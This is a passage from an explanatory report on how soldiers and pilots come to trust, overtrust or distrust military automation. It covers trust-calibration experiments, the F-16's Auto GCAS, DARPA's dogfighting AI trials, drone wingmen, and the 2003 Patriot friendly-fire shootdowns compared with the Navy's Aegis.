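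Software updates are a bigger problem for Guo and Yang's model, which assumes that reliability stays constant. Suppose engineers find and fix the fault behind the failure on mission 19. In the model, that failure still counts for 5 at mission 100, even though it can no longer happen. If an update introduces a new fault instead, the long record of successes will keep trust too high for a while. Some research reviewed by Lewis and colleagues suggests that people may judge automation only by their most recent experiences. That would help them adapt to an update but would also make them overreact to a short run of failures.

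Before revising their trust in a vehicle, operators have to notice that its reliability has changed, which can be hard. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) describes an experiment in which people watched a simulated robot sort objects in virtual reality and had difficulty detecting changes in its reliability. That task had only two possible outcomes, whereas a drone's performance also varies with wind, terrain and jamming, so a change in its reliability should be harder to detect.

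In another study, *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024), 80 people counted unusual objects on a screen with help from software agents that differed in capability and search strategy. The researchers varied the strategy because they suspected that performance alone could not account for trust. For example, two drones that find the same number of vehicles might earn different amounts of trust if one sweeps the area in neat lines and the other seems to wander.

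### Why people underuse good aids

People tend to rely too little on an automated aid, even when it is clearly good. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people tried to detect a signal with and without an aid, and the researchers compared their accuracy with the best they could have achieved by combining the aid's advice with their own judgement. People always fell short, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, because they did not increase their reliance on the aid enough.

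A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an operator identifies 70% of targets correctly without an aid, and accepts the aid's answer in a random half of cases. With an aid that is right 75% of the time, the operator would get 72.5% right, only 2.5 percentage points below the aid alone. If the aid improves to 95% and the operator's habit stays the same, the operator would get 82.5% right, which is 12.5 points below the aid.

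People's stated views of automation can also differ from how they use it. In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*, nearly 275 students took part in one of three visual detection experiments. Their answers favoured automated aids over human ones, but in practice they were more likely to underuse the automated aids. They also tended to rely on themselves rather than on either kind of aid.

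People can also rely too much on an automated aid. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* reports an experiment in which 91 students looked for camouflaged soldiers in 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base in Oklahoma. Some had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Whatever the aid's reliability, overreliance was more common than underuse, at rates of 0.27 and 0.13. In combat, overreliance on such an aid could mean overlooking an enemy or shooting at a friend. The results of these experiments conflict too much to support the assumption that operators naturally lean one way.

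### Explaining errors

Explaining why an automated aid might make mistakes can reduce distrust of it. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of Fort Sill with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the researchers had explained why it might make them. The explanation increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it.

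The explanation had this effect even when the aid did not deserve the extra trust. It made errors seem understandable without making them less frequent. The sergeant could react the same way after hearing in a briefing that the drone's image recognition "can struggle with complex scenes". When the drone next missed a truck, the sergeant would have an excuse for it but still wouldn't know when to expect another miss.

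A more useful explanation would describe where the errors occur. Suppose the drone flies over 100 vehicles and detects all 80 in the open but only 10 of the 20 in shade. If the sergeant knows this, the unit can accept the drone's results for open ground and have someone check the shaded areas. The explanation has then correctly raised the sergeant's trust in the drone over open ground and lowered it over shaded areas.

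To tell whether an explanation improves calibration, researchers have to compare how often people follow good advice with how often they follow bad advice. If an aid is right in 80 cases out of 100 and an operator follows its advice 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, the operator accepts 56 correct answers and 14 wrong ones. An explanation that only raises trust might increase both rates to 90%, so the operator would accept 72 correct answers but also 18 wrong ones. An explanation that helps the operator recognise likely errors might instead lead to the same 72 correct answers being accepted and only six wrong ones. The first explanation could easily score better on a questionnaire about trust.

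Hancock and colleagues recommended training that encourages trust in specific robots, from the start of their design until soldiers use them in the field. But encouraging soldiers to trust SWORD would have been harmful unless engineers had first stopped its unexpected movements.

### Displays that show plans, reasons and uncertainty

During a mission, a display can explain the vehicle's behaviour. It might show the drone's planned route, the reason for a detour, or the software's estimate of how likely an object is to be a truck. Israelsen uses the word "assurance" for any property or behaviour of a machine that raises or lowers a user's trust. A warning that the mission isn't going as expected is therefore an assurance, and a good one should make the operator more cautious. Israelsen also noted that researchers working on explainable AI had often treated trust only informally, so it was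 unclear how well their methods would work in practice.

Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues found that feedback about a robot's confidence changed how people divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of their trust in it. This may suit a unit well, because a sergeant who sees a drone's confidence drop over a smoky village could take control there and hand it back afterwards without changing their overall opinion of it. The benefit depends on the confidence display being accurate. If it shows high confidence when the software is wrong, it will encourage the operator to leave the drone in control when they should take over.

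Showing the reason for a recommendation doesn't necessarily help. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, by Patton, Wickens and colleagues, participants manoeuvred a simulated ship to find out which of six others was behaving in a hostile way. A good but imperfect automated aid highlighted the most likely suspect, and half the participants were also told why it had picked that ship. The explanation had little effect on performance.

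One explanation for such results is that operators have limited time to read. The project behind Desai's experiments reported on Grantome, a database of research grants, that feedback on a robot's status could raise trust but also increased the operator's workload. Fighter pilots who direct drone wingmen already have more data than they can easily absorb, so a paragraph of reasons for every manoeuvre could leave them worse off than a simple line showing where the drone will go next.

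The same project found that people trusted a robot more when they were less aware of what was happening around it. Designers could therefore raise trust by hiding that information, but this would be a very bad way to design a combat vehicle.

### From students to soldiers

Most of these experiments used students or other volunteers who had little to lose. Guo and Yang's participants earned $10 plus a bonus of up to $5, whereas a sergeant may have to answer for somebody's death if a drone fails. The participants' age probably matters less, since many soldiers are in their early twenties too.

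Danger seems to make distrust last longer. Lewis and colleagues report that people are less willing to use automation when bad consequences are more likely, and that after losing trust they take longer to resume using it when risk is high. A failure in combat could therefore damage trust much more than one in a laboratory. But a soldier under fire may have no better option than a machine they distrust, so laboratory studies are a poor guide to how often soldiers will use a drone.

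Feedback is also much better in a laboratory. Participants in the drone simulation learned almost immediately whether the detector had been right. If the sergeant's drone reports an empty wood and the unit goes round it, nobody may ever find out whether the wood was empty. The volunteers did 100 trials in an hour, whereas the sergeant will fly 100 missions over weeks or months, during which the software and weather will change.

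Soldiers, like students, have to infer a machine's reliability from a limited number of outcomes, so a bad first impression or a reassuring excuse probably influences them too. The exact weights and error rates are much less likely to apply to soldiers. Even in the laboratory, results vary a great deal with the task, and Lewis and colleagues note that some critics regard trust in automation as a "folk model" too vague to test.

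More realistic experiments could narrow the gap. *Exploring Human-Robot Trust During Teaming in a Real-World Testbed* (Robinette, Novitzky and colleagues, 2019) studied people in motorised kayaks who worked in teams with autonomous boats. They were on real water and could collide with other boats, but there was no combat. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 12 people with military command experience about what a useful experiment would need. They would accept a stand-in for a military task if teams had to process a lot of incoming data and make complex decisions. Judging slides one at a time for a hidden soldier doesn't meet that standard, so it is better evidence of how one operator reads one alert than of how a unit would come to trust a drone.

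## How training and experience build trust

Fighter pilots provide some of the best evidence on trust outside the laboratory. In September 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with software that takes the controls from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Pilots initially "did not really like" it, Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory told Air University. Most later came to accept it.

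The F-16's collision-avoidance software is autonomous, although the aircraft itself is not, because it has a pilot on board. The software detects the danger, times the recovery and flies it by itself, and the pilot may die if it fails.

### How the software prevents a crash

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground. A hard turn can drain blood from the brain until the pilot passes out. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) puts the average blackout at 12 seconds, followed by 15 seconds of recovery. A pilot in cloud may also feel level while diving upside down. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind.

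Earlier collision avoidance systems only sounded a warning. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out that a warning is useless to an unconscious pilot, and that a disoriented pilot may misread it or make the wrong manoeuvre.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an aircraft to stop it from hitting the ground. It uses the aircraft's position, a model of how the aircraft manoeuvres and a digital map of the terrain to calculate how much time remains before it is too late to recover. As that time runs down, two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other, meeting when 1.5 seconds remain. The software then rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 G (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The pilot can override the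 system or switch it off.

### Why it waits so long

The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) ranked its aims in this order: do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. Staying out of the way ranks above preventing collisions because pilots won't leave the system on if it keeps interrupting them. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a study for the US civil aviation regulator, note that civilian operators often ignore or disable collision systems that go off unnecessarily.

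To find out what pilots would tolerate, the developers had test pilots fly toward terrain and pull up when they reached their comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Earlier projects had defined an unwanted activation by height above the ground, but this one used time, and the flights produced the 1.5-second figure. Lyons and colleagues call this a "nuisance budget", meaning the time between the moment when a pilot would no longer object to a takeover and the last moment when the hardest pull-up would still clear the ground.

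A rough calculation shows why it also matters how hard the aircraft pulls up. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, so it loses 125 metres of height every second. In a pull-up it follows an arc whose radius is the speed squared divided by the acceleration that bends the path. At 5 G, about 4 G is left to bend the path after supporting the aircraft's weight, which gives a radius of about 1,600 metres. The height lost is the radius multiplied by (1 − cos 30°).

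| | 5 G pull-up | 2 G pull-up |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the pull-up | 1,600 m | 6,400 m |
| Height lost in the pull-up | 215 m | 855 m |
| Height lost in 1.5 seconds beforehand | 190 m | 190 m |
| Height at which the software takes over | about 400 m | about 1,050 m |

(This ignores the time needed to roll level and build up G.) A pilot who dives to fire at a ground target and plans to pull out at 600 metres would never notice the first system, but the second would spoil every attack.

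Intervening late only makes sense with accurate navigation and a good map. If the software overestimates the aircraft's height by 200 metres, the 190-metre margin is gone and the recovery starts too late.

The US Navy took unwanted activations just as seriously when it tested a similar system for older F/A-18 fighters. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025), one squadron flew 32 flights of dives and recoveries, while another flew 16 over desert and mountains to check that the software did not activate when it shouldn't.

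### What test pilots thought of it

Researchers from the Air Force, NASA and California State University studied the system's test pilots before it reached ordinary squadrons. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, covers 14 men and one woman aged 28 to 65. All had flown with the system at least once, and they had worked with it for a median of two and a half years. The team used questionnaires and interviews, watched test missions and joined the pilots at conferences and meals.

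The absence of false alarms raised trust the most. Pilots said that the software never pulled up sooner than they would have. It also helped that the software flew a manoeuvre they already knew from training, and that the arrowheads let them anticipate it. Some pilots had trusted the system before flying it because they respected the engineers. They were also more likely to believe a recommendation of a new technology from another pilot than from a manager or an engineer.

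Eleven of the pilots marked on a graph how much they had trusted the system at first and how much they trusted it now, compared with how capable they thought it was. They tended to start with too little trust and end up just below the line where trust matches capability. This is encouraging, but the pilots were recalling their earlier attitudes, and they estimated the system's capability themselves, so the graph doesn't show that their trust matched its measured performance.

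Most of the pilots were also surprisingly willing to give up control. On a ten-level scale of automation, 64% would accept level seven, where the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. The pilots with the least exposure to Auto GCAS chose the lowest levels.

Rumors that the system had failed in crashes undermined trust, although the aircraft that crashed had never carried it. Some pilots also thought they had flown with it when they had flown with a different system. Some people in the Air Force believed that crashing into the ground "weeds out the weak", so a good pilot shouldn't need help. The test pilots were less harsh, but a number of them recommended the software for their colleagues without mentioning that it might save their own lives too. Supporters eventually promoted it as an improvement in combat as well as safety, partly because combat systems were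 easier to fund.

Pilots in early development testing typically wanted the arrowheads off by default, while those in operational testing wanted them on. The arrowheads make the software predictable, but they also show pilots how much closer to the ground they can fly. One pilot admitted to being more comfortable flying lower with the system aboard.

These 15 people had helped to develop or test the software, so they probably liked it more than an average pilot would. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge this and note that interviews can't establish what caused the pilots' trust.

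### What ordinary squadrons thought

In later studies, between 2015 and 2018, the laboratory and its partners interviewed or surveyed about 500 F-16 pilots. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, surveyed 142 operational fighter pilots online and found that trust was related to the pilots' own characteristics, to what they had learned about the system and to the situation. Among F-16 pilots, use of the system was also strongly related to how useful they thought it was, and less so to how easy it was to use. A survey taken at one time can't show whether pilots used the system because they found it useful or came to see it as useful because they used it.

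In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a longer study. The pilots generally trusted Auto-GCAS, partly because it had performed reliably and saved lives. They tended to blame faults on the hardware. They reported that an activation didn't damage a pilot's reputation, which must have made it easier to talk openly about saves.

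### Counting the saves

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the system saved two pilots within four months of entering service. In the first case, it pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact.

In the most recent official count, from 2022, the Air Force credited the software with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, says there were 13 pilots in the 12 F-16s. F-22s have one seat each, so the total is 15 aircraft and 16 pilots. The Aviationist was still quoting the 2022 aircraft figures in November 2025, so the true total may well be higher.

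The three F-22 cases show how hard it can be to decide whether the software saved an aircraft. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes all three. In June 2020, a disoriented pilot over Alaska rolled almost upside down and dived at about 600 mph before the software recovered the aircraft. It came within 2,600 feet of the ground, and everyone accepts the case as a save. Over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016, the software only sounded an alert, and the pilot pulled up unaided. The Air Force Safety Center counts this and a third event, over the Pacific, as saves. Lockheed Martin, following another Pentagon office's analysis, counts neither, so its total is 13 aircraft and 14 pilots saved.

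In two other cases, both over Nevada, the pilots had passed out. The Safety Center told Popular Science that the pilots woke during the pull-up and helped recover their aircraft.

A list of saves leaves out crashes the software failed to prevent, so it can't show how reliable the software is. Pilots usually hear that the system should prevent up to 98% of such accidents, but that figure comes from comparing the design with past crashes. A commander would want to know how many F-16s have hit the ground since 2014 with the system installed and switched on.

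The list of saves may do more to build trust than the percentage. Each save has a pilot who can tell the story, and sometimes a cockpit recording that shows the ground rushing up and then dropping away. The Marine Corps identified a need for a similar system on its F/A-18s after the Air Force fielded Auto GCAS and the Corps had a run of fatal crashes. Such a system takes control away from the pilot, but Aviation Week reports that pilots and safety advocates have long pushed the Navy to put one on its newer fighters as well.

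### Trust in a dogfight

Auto GCAS does one job for a few seconds. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, began the Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to see whether pilots could trust software with a much harder task. It chose dogfighting, which pilots learn early in their careers and which has a clear winner. In August 2020 software from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The software had its opponent's exact position at every moment, which no real sensor could have provided.

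To measure trust, DARPA's researchers used an L-29, a two-seat jet trainer at the University of Iowa. A safety pilot in the front seat flew the aircraft by following the software's instructions, so the software seemed to be flying it. The pilot in the back managed a simulated battle on a display while sensors tracked that pilot's head, eyes and bodily responses. If the back-seat pilot kept looking outside to check on the flying, the researchers took this as a sign of low trust.

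Tracking when pilots look outside is a clever way to measure trust because it records their behavior while they are busy, without interrupting them with questions. But a pilot may look outside out of curiosity, or stop looking because the battle on the display becomes frantic. Calibrated trust would also mean checking more when the software flew badly and less when it flew well.

The programme then moved to the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force's Test Pilot School had modified so that different software could fly it. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over that period. By the end it was dogfighting against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at a combined 1,200 mph. The Air Force kept the results secret, but safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and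 didn't have to take over during the dogfights.

The flights showed that software could fly close to another aircraft while obeying safety rules, and that a test team could change it quickly without an accident. They are much weaker evidence that the software is reliable. Even if the software had not kept changing, 21 perfect flights would show a success probability of only about 87% in zero-failure testing.

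Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 and said afterwards that he would trust its software to decide whether to launch weapons. The flight had tested manoeuvring, so it had not shown him how well the software could tell an enemy from a friend.

### Introducing drone wingmen

Kendall, by then out of office, was more cautious about drone wingmen in July 2026. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) quotes him: "you have to accumulate a basis for trust over time". Kendall expects simulations and exercises to provide that basis.

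In 2025 the Air Force set up an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where operators can work out how to use the drones before regular squadrons receive them. Troops in Iraq and Afghanistan often had no such chance. In September 2026 Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test* reported that the drones were due to take part in an exercise called Emerald Flag.

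Simulators can give pilots some of the experience that builds trust in drones. A pilot can direct a drone through 50 simulated fights in the time it takes to arrange one real flight, and can watch it fail without losing an aircraft. If the simulator runs the same AI as the drone, the pilot can also learn how the drone tends to behave. Researchers have built a simulated mission in which an F-16 pilot sends drones against enemy air defences, and have used it to study a measure of the pilot's trust that is updated throughout the mission. But a simulator can't show the pilot how the drone will behave in conditions that the simulation leaves out.

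A pilot flying with several drones may also lose trust in all of them because one is unreliable. Lyons told PsyPost that the Air Force needs to understand this "pull-down effect". If one of four drones keeps losing its target because of a faulty sensor, the pilot should stop relying on that drone and keep using the others. But if the fault is in software that all four share, the pilot should distrust all of them, and a pilot in the middle of a fight has no quick way to tell which kind of fault it is.

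*Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that making Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine and permissions as well as training. Exercises don't settle what a pilot may delegate, so a pilot who trusts a drone completely will still steer it closely if the rules require it.

The case for the Air Force's approach rests mainly on Auto GCAS and common sense. The plan is sensible, but Kendall's view that exercises will produce trust is a prediction. The experimental unit could test this by recording how often pilots override the drones in their first and sixth months, and whether those overrides improved the result.

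### The Fort Bragg trials

In August 2026, soldiers at Fort Bragg in North Carolina tried out machines that might do part of one of the Army's most dangerous jobs, breaching obstacles. Engineers have to clear a path through mines, wire and ditches, usually under enemy fire. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) lists autonomous trucks, robots carrying breaching equipment, drone swarms, mine detectors and defences against enemy drones. A turret for shooting down drones fired only when a person authorised it.

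Soldiers planned routes and flew small drones themselves, and gave feedback to the Army and the manufacturers. Such practice lets soldiers find faults before anyone's life depends on the machines. The benefit of using robots is also easy to grasp, since each one sent into a minefield could mean one less engineer there.

People can be enthusiastic about that idea without trusting a particular robot. The trials gathered opinions and ideas for improvement, which are poor evidence of whether people's trust matches the robot's abilities. Elsewhere, Army researchers have measured trust in AI-enabled weapons among 114 soldiers in exercises, simulations and demonstrations.

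Soldiers may not have long to get used to autonomous breaching machines before they have to depend on them. In July the Army chose four companies to build prototypes that can breach minefields under fire, out of their operators' sight. It plans to assess a unit in early 2027. On 1 October its acting secretary ordered the creation of a command for autonomous systems. The command is to prioritize fielding systems for breaching, among other missions, by fiscal 2028.

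### When good outcomes are rare or hard to see

Auto GCAS has a narrow task and an obvious benefit, and pilots can take back control and fly with it every day. The X-62A shared some of these advantages, with a clear contest and a safety pilot aboard. Many missions that commanders want to delegate have few of these advantages.

Pilots can trust a system even if its successes are rare. Suppose 600 F-16s had carried Auto GCAS for all eight years from 2014 to 2022. Twelve saves would be one for every 400 years of an aircraft's service, so most pilots will never experience one. They fly again and again without the software intervening, and learn about the saves from other people. They can still trust it because each save is unmistakable and because the software stays in the background between saves, where it hardly burdens the pilot.

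Auto GCAS also benefits from an unusually favorable comparison, because the pilot is often unconscious when it takes over. A drone wingman is judged against an alert, trained pilot, so even a good drone may look unimpressive.

Taking back control is also harder when no pilot is on board. An F-16 pilot can override the software from the cockpit, but the operator of a drone navigating through jamming may have no link to override it with, and so may have to decide before launch whether to trust it.

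The worst problem is outcomes that operators never see. Suppose a scouting drone searches 100 woods, ten of which contain enemy soldiers. It finds the enemy in six and misses them in four, so it reports 94 woods as empty. If the unit later enters ten of those 94 at random, there is about a 63% chance that it will find all ten empty. The operators would then see a perfect record, even though the drone missed the enemy in 40% of the woods that contained them. More missions of the same kind would give them more experience without necessarily making their trust more accurate.

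This problem is milder in breaching. If a robot leaves one mine behind and each vehicle has a one-in-ten chance of driving over it, three vehicles have a 73% chance of all getting through safely, in which case the lane would look clear to the soldiers.

Exercises can give operators the feedback they otherwise lack. Organisers can hide vehicles in the woods or bury dummy mines, let the machine search, and then show the operators what it missed. Test pilots got similar feedback on Auto GCAS when they flew at real mountains and watched what the software did. But an enemy trying to survive may hide better than the organisers did.

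## How failures and overreliance damage trust

In the 1991 Gulf War, soldiers ran the US Army's Patriot air defence system in automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Its apparent success persuaded the Army to rely on the software. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and commanders took away the crews' authority to fire. Patriot is a missile battery, not a vehicle, but its history shows how trusting a machine too much can lead commanders to refuse to use it.

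### Why Patriot crews trusted the software

Soldiers control a Patriot battery's radar and launchers from a van. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot; in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot's radar scans the crowded sky below. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

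The Army changed its mind about automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control every step of an interception. After 1991 it kept using automatic mode while cutting its crews' training and experience. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the dangers, but it had no effect. A warrant officer who investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

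*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of Army operational tests had shown Patriot's software confusing one kind of target with another, but operators' training never covered this. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". The Army's inquiry criticised their training for relying on "rote drills", which a crew could pass without practising how to tell that the software was wrong.

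### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began descending at about 18,000 feet, a Patriot missile battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them. The battery sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

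The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have, so a descending aircraft could meet them. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of what else was in the air.

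The board says the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may count from different moments, but a minute might have been enough to ask the neighbouring battery about the target, and ten seconds would not. The board thought waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, since the software would have reclassified it once its path changed. But the crew had learned to fire early, and waiting could have killed them if the target had been a missile.

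*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder and found that the crew that shot the jet down had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted the rules themselves among the causes.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, commanders wanted an additional check before a Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

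On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found an F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Navy Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

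Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that a military investigation attributed the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The standby arrangement also deserves much of the blame, because it turned a routine order to get ready into an order to shoot. The director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure.

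The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one. But it also shot down two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the error rate was only about 0.005%, yet those two shootdowns made up two of Patriot's 11 engagements. The Board thought that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even very rare mistakes mattered.

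### From too much trust to too little

After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile can easily hit before the Air Force grants permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war.

In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre calls the loss of trust "even more catastrophic" than the shootdowns, which killed three people. Commanders were worried about chemical warheads, yet they had given up a system that had dealt with every missile so far. It was luck that no more ballistic missiles came for Patriot to stop.

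Pilots had also lost confidence in the Patriot. UPI (2003) reported that White's last e-mail home had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns. In a third incident, an F-16 destroyed the radar of a Patriot battery that had locked on to it. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) quotes a relieved anonymous pilot: "That's one radar they can't target us with any more." Although these pilots never operated a Patriot, they had to fly in front of one, and the Air Force had to take their safety into account.

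The Army's earlier overreliance made this reversal more likely. Crews had learned to trust Patriot as a whole, with little training in when it was likely to be wrong. They also had little practice judging targets themselves, so when the system failed, commanders couldn't simply hand the decisions back to them. Hawley writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. A commander with such a crew who no longer trusts the automation has little choice but to stop using the system.

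After the first shootdown, commanders could have required outside confirmation before anyone fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile, and left the defence against ballistic missiles unchanged. This narrower restriction might have worked better, but it would not have saved White, because the software reported that the interceptor that hit his aircraft had been launched against a ballistic missile. By 2 April, commanders had seen Patriot fail in two different ways in under two weeks and had no quick way to find out whether there was a third, so their drastic response was understandable.

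### What the Navy's Aegis system adds

The Navy's Aegis system connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and can detect and fire at a target without human help. It was developed in the same period as Patriot, and the Pentagon considered building one system for both services. Montgomery, a Navy commander who wrote about the two systems at the Naval War College, found that the services had trained people to use them very differently.

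Before a deployment, an Aegis crew writes "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules based on a target's speed, height, course and identification signal. The crew should rewrite these rules when the ship moves to a region with different threats. Patriot, by contrast, used the same criteria for anti-radiation missiles worldwide, without adjusting them to local threats. Aegis ships also have a Fire Inhibit Switch, which is turned with a key and physically disables the launchers. The captain normally decides whether to fire.

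Aegis operators told Montgomery that they did not trust the system to fight by itself. They weren't sure how all the rules would interact, and they knew that the radar could miss real objects and detect imaginary ones. Their distrust is healthier than unquestioning trust, but it isn't quite calibrated, because an operator who distrusts a set of rules that nobody understands may be underusing a good system.

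After 2003, the Army tested a new command post for Patriot battalions because it had accepted that two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone. It borrowed the concept from the combat information centre on the Navy's Aegis cruisers.

The comparison shows that two services can give people very different roles in supervising similar automation, but not that the Navy's approach prevents mistakes. A cruiser has a larger team than a Patriot van, and the two systems have faced different threats in different airspace. A fair test would compare how often each system fires at friendly aircraft under similar conditions.

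Aegis crews have also shot down aircraft by mistake. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. On 22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a Navy F/A-18 for a Houthi cruise missile and shot it down as it came in to land on an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The jet's two aviators ejected before the missile hit, and rescuers picked them up. A minute later, the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation.

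The captain of the Gettysburg decided to fire, and investigators concluded that the decision was wrong given all the information available. But the ship's identification system had been failing on and off, and the people on watch did not know it was down. The cruiser had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group. A person who makes the final decision has a chance to catch the machine's mistake, but this captain had bad information and a team that couldn't correct it.

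Human control also takes time. Montgomery opens with an invented scenario in which a destroyer's crew has set Aegis to wait for permission. The crew has less than five seconds' warning of a supersonic missile attack and loses the ship. Hawley similarly concedes that Patriot operators who control the automation too tightly will be overwhelmed in a large enough missile attack.

### Taking over when a vehicle fails

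Michael Vane, the Army general who asked Hawley to investigate the shootdowns, wanted to know how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at watching a system that nearly always works, and slow to understand what is happening when they suddenly have to step in. They also get less practice at the job they are supposed to take over.

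The problem is worse for someone supervising several vehicles. In its 2012 report, the Defense Science Board noted that one operator had controlled four uncrewed combat aircraft in a Pentagon research programme, but only when everything went to plan. Nobody had explored what would happen if a vehicle failed badly or the situation suddenly changed. The more an operator is concentrating on something else, the harder it is to find and correct the fault.

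Suppose an operator supervises eight drones. Each needs help about once every two hours, at random, and each rescue takes ten minutes. While the operator is rescuing one drone, there is about a 44% chance that at least one of the other seven will need help too. With four drones, the chance is about 22%. These figures assume that the drones fail independently. If an enemy starts jamming all of them, the operator could have eight emergencies at once.

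The Board called it a fallacy to compare one operator managing many drones to an air traffic controller safely handling many aircraft, as supporters of that arrangement sometimes do. When an airliner's engine fails, a pilot on board flies the aircraft and already knows what it was doing. A drone's supervisor has to be both controller and pilot. They may have been looking at dots on a map, and must suddenly fly a damaged aircraft whose exact condition they don't know.

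The objection is strongest for drones that need a person to rescue them. A drone that can land itself or circle safely after a fault gives its supervisor more time, and a unit may accept losing a cheap drone rather than try to rescue it. A commander should therefore consider both how often a vehicle fails and what it does in the first minute after a failure.

### Automation bias

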